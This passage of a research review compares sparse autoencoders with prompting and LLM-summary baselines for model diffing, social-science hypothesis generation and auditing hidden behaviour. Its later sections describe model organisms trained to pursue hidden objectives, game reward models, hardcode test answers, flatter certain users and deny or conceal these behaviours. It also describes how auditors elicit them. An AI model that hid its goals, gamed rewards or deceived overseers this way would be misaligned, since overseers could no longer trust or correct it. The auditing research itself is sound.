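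Under this formula, very different hypotheses can get the same score. A hypothesis with f = 0.10 and a = 1 applies to 50 of 500 prompts and is right about all of them, so its score is 50/500, or 0.10. One with f = 1 and a = 0.55 applies to all 500 and is right about 275 and wrong about 225, so its score is (275 − 225)/500, also 0.10. The first describes an uncommon behaviour that identifies the model every time it appears. The second beats chance by only a little more than two standard errors. If dozens of hypotheses are tested, a few worthless ones could do as well by luck.

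The measure matters just as much for real hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues studied a version of Qwen 2.5 7B finetuned on risky financial advice. Such finetuning can make a model behave badly in other areas too. The last column shows the formula applied to four of their results.

| Hypothesis about the finetuned model | Pipeline | f | a | f(2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | LLM | 0.034 | 1.000 | 0.034 |
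| Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 0.172 | 0.965 | 0.160 |
| Invents facts | LLM | 0.391 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
| Gives much shorter answers | LLM | 0.826 | 0.942 | 0.730 |

The plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice ranks last by a wide margin on the old score. A safety reviewer would want to read it first, even though it applied to only about 17 of the 500 test prompts.

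Frequency and accuracy don't measure importance, so Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interest and for level of abstraction. The abstraction scale runs from claims about details such as a punctuation mark to claims about how a model handles uncertainty. The researchers also reported an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.

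### What each pipeline found

Both pipelines found that the finetuned Qwen model gave harmful advice. Only the LLM pipeline reported that the model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68 and that it invented facts. Only the SAE pipeline found that the model tended to promote aggressive growth strategies in business and finance. The change in length is useful to know, but a word-counting script would have revealed it with little effort.

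Kempf and colleagues next compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. This was closer to practical use because nobody had documented the differences. Both pipelines found that the preview used more tables and headings. The LLM pipeline described tables as a way "to present organized and structured information", while the SAE pipeline named the pipe and hyphen characters that draw them. Only the SAE pipeline explicitly reported more mathematical notation in the preview. A simple text search confirmed both changes, with tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers and equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

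The two pipelines performed similarly overall. Average accuracy was above 87% for both on the two finetuned models. On the Gemini versions it was 72.3% for the SAE and 63.4% for the LLM, so the SAE had some advantage where the differences were subtle. Frequencies varied too widely to give either an advantage. The SAE's hypotheses about Qwen averaged slightly higher ratings for interest (2.7 against 2.2). The LLM's hypotheses were more abstract in every comparison, and the judge usually accepted more of them.

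The third test used a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had finetuned to assume its user is a woman. Neither pipeline found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these were only side effects of the finetuning.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The finetuned model did assume the user was female on suitable questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, but a language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to bring this out. The team sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the original and the finetuned model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A larger check with 513 carefully selected prompts gave the same result. Because the behaviour was hardly present in the answers, a pipeline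 that uses only answers had almost nothing to find. Better prompts, or a method that reads the finetuned model's activations, might have exposed it.

### Why a win became a tie

Kempf and colleagues changed the baseline, the measure and the models under comparison at the same time, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. The stronger baseline probably matters, because the clustering version was already close to the SAE in several earlier comparisons and the new pipeline fixed some of its obvious weaknesses. Splitting the score removed the reward for hypotheses that apply everywhere but barely distinguish the models.

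The choice of models may matter as much. All three of the new tests compare two models, a setting in which Jiang and colleagues had found no advantage in coverage for the SAE. Their stronger results came from comparing one model with nine others, and Kempf and colleagues didn't repeat that test with the improved LLM pipeline. The SAE's lead in that test has therefore been shown only against the weaker baselines.

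For comparisons of two models, SAEs and LLM summaries are tied. An SAE that did equally well at clearly lower total cost would meet the requirement, and the earlier token counts suggest that it might. But cost isn't one of the five measures that Kempf and colleagues used, and both pipelines have changed since Jiang and colleagues counted tokens. The fine detail that SAEs pick up is useful to someone tracking changes in formatting, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether a model has become dangerous. In one case the SAE pipeline reported that the finetuned Qwen model used more connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harmful actions, and a reader could easily overlook the mention of harmful actions.

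### The limits of an LLM judge

Nearly all these results depend on a language model's judgments, which are not always consistent. In the study of the gender assumption, two travel articles both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge model labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. Two versions of the judge also gave different answers about which model made the assumption more often on English prompts.

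Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences, wrote the hypotheses and then judged them, so if it tends to misread a certain kind of answer, it may confirm its own mistake. This could be one reason the judge accepted more hypotheses from the LLM pipeline than from the SAE pipeline, where a different system chooses what to look at. Checks that need no judge, like the text search for tables, are more convincing, but they work only for things a script can count.

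A judge can rate only the hypotheses it receives, so a pipeline could get perfect accuracy on twenty harmless findings while missing the one dangerous change. Planted behaviours help researchers detect such misses, because they know what the pipeline should have found.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) address some of these problems with a newer LLM pipeline. They group prompts by subject, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask for a single hypothesis. A second language model then scores new answers without being told which model wrote them. The researchers test whether the scores separate the two models statistically, with a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted hypotheses. This procedure allows for errors in the judge's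 scores and guards against accepting hypotheses that pass by chance because many were tested.

To test the pipeline, Pope and colleagues used an added instruction to give a Gemini model each of 36 personas in turn. They looked for each persona using prompts written for the other 35. The pipeline recovered the right persona in all four runs for each one, and on average 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. This is encouraging, but a persona instruction affects nearly every answer. The gender assumption, which affected very few, would be a much harder test. Still, future work claiming that SAEs are better at model diffing should use a pipeline of this kind as its baseline.

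### Crosscoders and BehaviorBox

Two other dictionary methods can find differences that may not be visible in a sample of answers. A *crosscoder* is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for two models. Each latent has a direction in both models, and a latent that matters to only one of them may point to a difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applies this method to models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, because a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations. The new version therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and the latents in that part can't help reconstruct the other model's activations.

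The researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Raising its value made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and lowering it made the model answer more truthfully. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a latent for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they were surprised to find a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they raised its value, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

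Most latents reserved for one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening that needs careful follow-up. Its results also vary between training runs. The latent for party alignment appeared in all three runs of the main version, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

Their main experiments compare the new crosscoder with other crosscoders, so they leave open the most practical question, which is whether it works better than an LLM summary. Refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square or to reproduce a copyrighted text are visible in a model's answers, so an LLM pipeline with enough varied prompts might find both. The crosscoder could still have an advantage if it revealed such behaviour without a prompt that triggers it. A fair test would give both methods the same pairs of models and the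 same budget, and count how many confirmed differences each one finds.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It represents each word by 768 numbers from an embedding model, plus the probability that each of the two models gave the word. An SAE with 3,000 latents then groups words that are similar in both meaning and probabilities. The researchers scale up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the input's total magnitude, so that the embedding doesn't outweigh them. They keep only latents with a clear gap between the models, and a language model labels the ones they keep.

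The results are specific. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 were better than the 7-billion-parameter versions at archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the base version at predicting text overall, but better on 17 of the 26 groups of words that separated the two. Tjuatja and Neubig also used the groups to predict which of two models would produce certain strings more often when generating text freely, and six of eight predictions were statistically significant.

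That test shows that the findings carry over to generated text, but not that an SAE was the best way to reach them. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the method mainly by inspecting the groups, and compared it with perplexity, an overall measure of how well a model predicts text. An LLM given only the models' answers would be a poor baseline, because BehaviorBox also uses the models' probabilities. A better baseline would be to show a language model, in context, the words whose probabilities differ most between the two models and ask what those words have in common. Neither BehaviorBox nor the crosscoder has been tested against an LLM summary.

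## Prompting and topic models as alternatives for generating hypotheses from text

Social scientists often have texts paired with an outcome, such as headlines with click rates or restaurant reviews with star ratings. They want to find features of the text that predict the outcome and can be described in plain language. Each feature is a hypothesis, for example that headlines which mention surprise get more clicks. Peng and colleagues used this task as one of two positive cases in their argument for SAEs as a tool for discovering unknown concepts.

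*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, HypotheSAEs, with a topic model, two methods built on language models, and versions of HypotheSAEs without the SAE.

### From a headline to a tested hypothesis

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that showed its visitors different headlines for the same article at random. Movva and colleagues took pairs of headlines for the same article and asked which one had the higher click rate. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for tuning and 4,400 for the final test. Their illustration starts with the headline "I Was Surprised At The Largest Buyer Of Elections In My State", which goes through five steps:

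1. A model from OpenAI turns the headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers.
2. An SAE trained on the embeddings of the training headlines converts this list into latent values. For headlines the team used two SAEs side by side, with 256 and 32 latents, of which at most 8 and 4 are active on any text. Suppose that one latent, which has no label yet, is active on this headline.
3. For every pair, a script subtracts one headline's latent values from the other's. A regression predicts the winner from these differences, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The team adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 latents keep a weight. If headlines that activate our latent tend to win, it should be among them.
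4. GPT-4o reads ten headlines that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what sets the first ten apart. One of the strong examples is about people who rescue a dog and find "A Big Surprise". GPT-4o writes three candidate labels, GPT-4o-mini applies each to 200 headlines, and the team keeps the label that best matches the latent. Here it is "mentions being surprised or shocked".
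5. GPT-4o-mini marks which of the test headlines fit the label. A regression on all 20 labels then shows which of them predict clicks. Because there are 20 hypotheses, each needs a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

The hypothesis about surprise passed. Its separation score was 0.16, which is the average outcome for texts that fit the label minus the average for texts that don't.

The last step uses only the label, so a hypothesis can't pass just because the latent behind it was predictive. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much the label can lose. If S is the size of the separation score, then

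|S(label) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(label doesn't fit), P(latent inactive)).

Precision is how often the latent is active when the label fits, and recall is how often the label fits when the latent is active. Suppose both are 0.95, the label fits 5% of headlines, and the latent is active on 5%. The right-hand side is then 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, so a latent with a separation score of 0.16 gives a hypothesis with a score of at least 0.11. If precision and recall fall to 0.84, the right-hand side rises to 0.17, which exceeds the latent's score, so the hypothesis is no longer guaranteed a score above zero.

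Labels matter in practice too. For 20 latents from Yelp restaurant reviews, the team generated ten labels each. The best-fitting set of labels explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. One latent predicted ratings fairly well when its label mentioned disputes about billing or refunds, but not at all under a vaguer label about restaurants responding to complaints. This qualifies the argument that label errors do little harm in discovery, because a researcher who rejects a bad hypothesis after testing it on new data still misses the good hypothesis that a better label would have given.

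### Results against a topic model and two language-model methods

The topic model was BERTopic, which sorts texts into clusters by their embeddings and has a language model name each cluster. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples, then to generate new ones from the examples that the current hypotheses get wrong. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons, keeping only the labels that improve the prediction.

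The first test had known answers. The team took Wikipedia articles and bills from the US Congress, and set the outcome to 1 if a text belonged to any of the five most common topics. Each method had to identify those topics. The team measured how well the hypotheses matched the true topics using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. On Wikipedia, HypotheSAEs scored 0.58, BERTopic 0.48, and the other two 0.15 each. On bills, HypotheSAEs (0.67) barely beat BERTopic (0.65), and an LLM judge found BERTopic's hypotheses closer in meaning to the true topics.

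The second test used headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches from Congress. For the speeches, the outcome was the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset.

| Method | Significant: headlines | Significant: Yelp | Significant: Congress | Time on Congress | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
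| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 905 minutes | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 575 minutes | $11.02 |

Together, the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs also predicted the outcomes best, except on Yelp, where HypoGeniC did slightly better. But some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses on Yelp, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", more or less restate the star rating.

Three researchers then rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and Congress. Movva and colleagues report that a majority of the raters found 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs helpful and 29 interpretable. Of the 30, 23 met both conditions, and BERTopic came second with 7.

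The costs include training the SAE, which takes minutes because the dictionary is small. Without the check on candidate labels, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15, as little as the topic model, and still produced 14 significant hypotheses on Congress. HypoGeniC and NLParam are expensive because a language model has to apply the candidate hypotheses to every training text. Prompting a model for hypotheses without this step could be far cheaper.

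### Removing only the SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from these methods in many ways besides the SAE, such as learning from more of the data, using a different prompt to write labels, and checking the labels before use. Any of these differences could explain its better results. The most informative baseline is therefore the same pipeline with only the SAE removed, because any difference in performance must then come from the SAE.

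This comparison was missing from the March 2025 version of the paper. In the final version, Movva and colleagues thank the conference's reviewers for suggesting both the comparison and the human ratings. They tried three replacements for the latents: the embedding's 1,536 numbers, a compressed version with 256 numbers, and the 20 neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome.

| Features that the language model labels | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | Average predictiveness | Fit of labels (F1) |
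|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Numbers in the embedding | 30 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| Neurons of a small network | 27 | 0.699 | 0.640 |
| Compressed embedding | 23 | 0.697 | 0.547 |

The SAE clearly helps. The gap between 45 and 30 would be almost three standard errors if the hypotheses were independent. SAE latents are easier to label and their labels are more specific, so the labels overlap less and more of them stay significant in a shared regression.

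Even without an SAE, the rest of the pipeline produced 30 significant hypotheses, more than NLParam (24), BERTopic (23) or HypoGeniC (20). The SAE added only 0.011 to average predictiveness. It helps a lot when a researcher wants many distinct hypotheses, but little when the main goal is to predict the outcome.

The labels in the second row, which describe single embedding numbers, scored below 0.67. A label that fits every text would get that score on a sample that is half strong and half weak examples. Oddly, half of the resulting hypotheses were still significant. This may be because GPT-4o, when shown twenty restaurant reviews, tends to name something that matters for ratings, whether or not it describes the feature it was asked about.

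The replacements are also fairly weak, since a single number in an embedding rarely means anything on its own. Overlapping clusters that went through the same selection, labelling and checking would be harder to beat. BERTopic comes close, but it puts each text in only one cluster and labels the clusters differently.

### How strong the other baselines were

All the language models in these tests came from the now old GPT-4o family. HypoGeniC used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, its default, to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o for labelling. Both language-model methods learned from at most 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs learned from 114,000 on Congress and 200,000 on Yelp. Still, 20,000 was far more than either method had used in its original paper, and the team allowed them up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs.

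Movva and colleagues tuned the methods less evenly. They chose the SAE's size and BERTopic's minimum cluster size separately for each dataset, but ran HypoGeniC and NLParam mostly on default settings. For Wikipedia and the bills, they also chose which texts to show the labelling model so that its labels would be about as specific as the known topics.

The comparison with word counts was only partial. An earlier study by economists had listed 300 phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after the regression controlled for the phrases. The hypotheses are also easier to read. For example, the phrase list contains "oil companies", while the matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises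 them. But the list was fixed in advance, and a classifier trained on all the words in the same speeches would have been a stronger baseline for prediction.

The hypothesis about Congress most strongly associated with Republicans, that a speech contains the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", turned out to be misleading. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, found that speakers from the majority party use this phrase, whichever party that is. In their data, 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they accounted for the session, the phrase no longer predicted party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it was associated with Democrats. Held-out speeches from the same period have the same imbalance, so testing on them can't reveal the problem. BERTopic's results were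 misleading in the same way, with procedural requests at the top of its Republican list.

### Later comparisons by other groups

Sengupta and colleagues also ran HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on ten tasks as baselines for their method, ExperiGen. In ExperiGen, one language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, and another writes and runs code to test it while accounting for other factors. The first agent then revises the hypothesis based on the results. The table shows how often GPT-4o predicted the outcome correctly on five of the tasks, both when given each method's hypotheses and when simply asked for a prediction.

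| Task | ExperiGen | HypoGeniC | HypotheSAEs | Asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 78.0% | 76.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| Headline engagement | 70.0% | 63.2% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| Persuasive arguments | 94.0% | 93.0% | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Party of speaker in Congress | 79.4% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| Changing a Reddit user's view | 77.5% | 61.0% | 59.2% | 65.0% |

ExperiGen's lead may be somewhat inflated, because it is the team's own method. The comparison between HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC is more neutral, since the team developed neither and both used Qwen3-32B to propose hypotheses. HypotheSAEs lost to HypoGeniC on eight of the ten tasks, tied on one and won only on Congress.

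The amount of data probably explains much of this reversal. Congress had 40,000 training examples, while five of the tasks had fewer than 1,000, which is very little for training an SAE. The measure also differs, because hypotheses score well if they help a language model predict, even if they are as obvious as disappointment in a bad review. Asking directly produces no hypotheses, so it is a baseline for prediction but not for discovery.

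ExperiGen can also test hypotheses that involve more than a single text. It found that people who are among the first to reply to a Reddit post are about twice as likely to change the poster's mind (19.9% against 9.5%). An SAE that reads only the text of each reply cannot represent the order of replies. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's but 20 to 25% of those from earlier methods.

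Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) got results more favourable to SAEs in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They wanted to find differences that hold within a group, such as among speeches on policy rather than procedure. An SAE suits this because its latents stay fixed while the researcher changes the statistics used to select them. Their main method subtracts each group's average from the latent values and the outcome, so that only differences within groups count, and gives rare groups more weight.

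To test it, they built two piles of bill summaries that covered the same six topics but differed in subtopic, such as mental health in one and the drug industry in the other. Each method could name three differences, and only those within the three social-policy topics counted. The table shows how similar an LLM judge found each method's answers to the true ones, from 0 to 1. In the last column, social policy makes up 20% of the first pile and 80% of the second.

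| Method | Even piles | Uneven piles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model shown texts from the correct subtopics | 0.750 | 0.723 |
| SAE, selection within groups | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| SAE, ordinary selection | 0.557 | 0.393 |
| Language model shown randomly split texts | 0.280 | 0.347 |
| Prompting, with each text's group marked | 0.330 | 0.057 |
| Prompting, without groups | 0.323 | 0.067 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.4 didn't consistently improve prompting. This is the best evidence so far that SAEs keep an advantage over a more recent model, but the test favours them in several ways. Xu and colleagues chose the SAE settings that came closest to the true answers on validation data, but didn't tune the prompts. The prompts included at most 100 texts from each pile. If one pile is mostly about government and the other mostly about social policy, a model gets little credit for reporting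 exactly this. Ordinary SAE selection has the same problem, and on uneven piles it did hardly better than a language model shown randomly split texts. On even piles, prompting with groups still matched it on F1 (0.410 against 0.394).

Xu and colleagues also asked experts to rate hypotheses about speeches in Congress and transcripts of maths lessons. On a scale from 1 to 5, hypotheses found only by the new selection method averaged 3.10 for helpfulness, and those found only by ordinary selection averaged 2.50. Each set contained five hypotheses, and two experts rated each dataset. Both sets came from an SAE, so the ratings are evidence about how to select latents but not about whether to use an SAE.

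HypotheSAEs therefore beat the baselines of early 2025 on large collections of text, but HypoGeniC usually does better on small ones. Even on large collections, HypotheSAEs probably would not beat a current model that can read thousands of texts and run its own tests, since ExperiGen beat it on Congress as well. ExperiGen is more elaborate than a simple prompt, though, and a fair comparison would have to account for the compute used in its many rounds of testing.

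### SAEs as topic models

A mathematical argument links SAEs more closely to one of these baselines. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes. In the classic version, called latent Dirichlet allocation, the model produces each word by picking a theme from the document's mixture and then a word from that theme. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, do the same for embeddings. Each contribution adds a small step in the direction of one theme. With many small contributions, the embedding x becomes

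x = Df + noise,

where the columns of D are the directions of the themes and f contains their strengths, none of them negative.

To find the most probable strengths for a given embedding, one minimises the negative logarithm of their probability. Noise with variance σ² contributes the squared error divided by 2σ². If the model also assumes that a larger total strength is exponentially less likely, at a rate β, this contributes β times the total. The sum is

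‖x − Df‖² / 2σ² + β(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the SAE's training loss with λ = 2σ²β, apart from the constant b. Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes rather than levers for steering, which would explain why SAEs do better at discovery than at control. The derivation doesn't quite establish this conclusion, because the same loss also follows from a model in which each latent is an independent mechanism with exponentially distributed strength, and the formula doesn't rule out steering with such a mechanism.

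They also built a topic model on this basis. It learns which words go with each latent, then merges thousands of latents into however many topics the user wants, without retraining. They report that its topics are more coherent than those of strong topic-model baselines on both text and images, and similarly varied. Coherence measures whether the words in a topic belong together, so these results support using the model to describe a collection, but they don't show that its topics predict an outcome.

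If SAEs are a kind of topic model, topic models are their natural baseline, and the earlier results make more sense. BERTopic nearly matched HypotheSAEs on bills, most of which have one main subject. It did far worse on headlines, where a single one can mention surprise, a woman and a video. An SAE can represent all three at once, while BERTopic assigns each headline to only one cluster.

### Embeddings and activations

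HypotheSAEs succeeded with an SAE that differs from the ones that failed at detection and steering. It takes one embedding per text as input instead of the activations at every token. It has between 32 and about 4,000 latents, learned from the texts under study, whereas Gemma Scope 2 has hundreds of thousands, learned from general text. Movva and colleagues don't use it to explain how any model works. Their results support sparse dictionaries as a tool for exploring large text collections, but they can't show that an SAE trained on a model's activations has found the model's own concepts, or that it would generate hypotheses equally well.

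Jiang and colleagues made the closest comparison between SAEs trained on activations and language models, but they used a different task, and their results depended on how many models they compared. Carlson (2025) has since applied such SAEs to economics in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. A language model with an existing SAE reads each text, such as a survey answer, and a script records which of roughly 10,000 latents are active. A statistical test then compares the groups of texts on every latent, and a language model labels the latents that differ. Because the SAE is already trained, the method works with only a few hundred texts, too few to train an SAE like those in HypotheSAEs.

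Testing 10,000 latents would normally produce hundreds of false findings. Carlson therefore limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k in advance. A larger k allows the procedure to detect more real differences. The procedure leaves researchers few choices, so it is harder to steer towards a result they want. It takes about an hour on a single rented processor.

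Carlson applied the framework to three published studies, including an experiment on how access to a language model changes people's professional writing. The framework reproduced existing findings, refined others and added new ones. Comparing its results with what the original researchers had found by other means is a demanding check on whether the discoveries are real, but a language model given the same few hundred answers might have made the same discoveries.

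## Ordinary prompting as an alternative for finding hidden behaviour in models

Researchers who study hidden behaviour in language models often plant the behaviour themselves, as in the tests with planted correlations. They can then count how often an auditor finds it with an SAE, with another tool that reads activations, or just by talking to the model.

### How an auditing game works

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and usually also to deny it when asked. Such a model, deliberately given a known problem for study, is called a *model organism*. Auditors who don't know the behaviour then investigate the model with a set of tools, and they succeed if they describe the behaviour correctly. The value of a tool is the difference between the success rates with and without it.

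Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in March 2025. Their model had learned to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would reward, even when users would dislike the result. For example, it added chocolate to recipes for no good reason. Three of the four human teams worked this out. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it.

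Both active SAE latents and a semantic search of the training documents pointed auditors towards the hidden objective, so SAEs did no better than text search on that model. However, text search requires access to the training data, which auditors in later games didn't have.

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Most later games use a language model as the auditor, which can repeat a game hundreds of times.

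### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never say it. Another model follows an encoded instruction but won't reveal it. The User Gender models answer as though they know whether the user is a man or a woman, but deny knowing.

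The auditor was a small language model that was told what type of secret to look for. In the baseline, it received one prompt and its answer, then guessed the secret. In the other conditions, it also received evidence from one technique.

An SAE produces too many active latents to hand over, so the team ranked them by

score = a × ln(1/d),

where a is the latent's average value on the chosen tokens and d is the share of general text on which it is active. A latent with an average of 2 that is active on 0.1% of text scores 2 × ln(1000), or about 13.8. One with an average of 5 that is active on half of all text scores only about 3.5. The auditor then saw either the labels of the top latents or the words closest to their directions. The words generally worked better. The team also tried the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from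 them.

On ordinary questions, evidence from both SAEs and the logit lens helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of evidence from the model before finetuning mostly didn't help, so the techniques were detecting something finetuning had added. These results alone would have looked like a success for SAEs.

It also included questions that asked directly for the secret, and for these the researchers added black-box methods. The best of these methods either write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. They uncovered the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. SAEs and the logit lens again beat the bare baseline but did much worse than the best black-box methods. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models.

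SAEs failed this comparison on two of the three kinds of secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret. The secret may then be missing from the activations, leaving nothing for an SAE to find. A black-box method avoids this by changing the input until the model uses the secret. They also concede that a capable auditor might get the secrets out through a longer conversation, which would weaken the case for every technique in the study.

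### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hardcoding the answers to the tests when a programming problem is impossible. They made four versions of each, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to hide it.

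To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that display it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To teach concealment, they collected answers in which the model admitted the behaviour and rewrote them to remove the admission. They trained some versions only to imitate the rewritten answers, and the others with KTO, a method that also penalises the original admissions.

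The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write 25,000 tokens and then had to make ten predictions, and an LLM judge checked whether any of them was right. There were 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs on each model, so each configuration had 896 runs:

- One configuration offered chat alone.
- Four added a black-box tool. The agent could start the model's answer, have the model write user messages, have it continue plain text outside the chat format, or read conversations that an automated auditing program called Petri had already held with it.
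- Three added a prompt writer, a second language model that produces 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time for one of these black-box tools (all except Petri).
- Five added a white-box tool: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) or one of two kinds of steering.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompt writer | 58.0% |
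| Writing user messages, with prompt writer | 53.2% |
| Starting the answer, with prompt writer | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three black-box tools without prompt writer | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The next table shows the average for all five tools.

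| Planted through | Concealment training | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

These changes almost cancel out, so the white-box tools gave little benefit on average. Steering towards honesty did so badly that it lowered the average, and the other four tools averaged roughly 3 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the strongest. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

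The comparison somewhat favours the prompt writer. It could produce 100 inputs per call, and its output didn't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit. The agent could also give the prompt writer a hint about what to look for. The SAE tool always returned latents from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't direct it to a topic. Some of the gap between 58.0% and the SAE's result may come from having more and better-chosen inputs. Running the SAE on the prompt writer's inputs would show how much.

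The success of the winning tool, continuing plain text, also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two types of model trained on documents, probably because those models tend to reproduce similar documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest type, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A model whose behaviour emerged during normal training might have no such documents to reproduce.

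Because of an error in the training data, the first KTO models sometimes wrote the user's reply after their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The figures above are from the new runs.

### A case where SAEs helped and simpler tools helped more

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and imitation, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The active latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

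The difference is probably real. If the SAE had no effect, a split as uneven as 1 and 8 in its favour would happen less than 1% of the time, although the researchers had 56 models to choose an example from. A study that compared SAEs only with chat could have reported an eightfold improvement.

But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the black-box tools with a prompt writer succeeded in 15. The gap between 8 and 15 successes is exactly as unlikely to be luck as the gap between 1 and 8, since counting failures instead of successes turns one into the other. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, among 12 in total, to tune their tools, so all of these results may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

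In a second case, a black-box tool found something that no white-box tool did. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversations do not reveal this. But when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to check how the model treated people from other companies. With a prompt writer, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

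### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence about a behaviour without making the agent more successful. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three causes.

Agents often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. Agents never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a prompt writer. Agents that could write the start of the model's answer often chose words the model would have used anyway. The prompt writer helped so much largely because it did this work for them.

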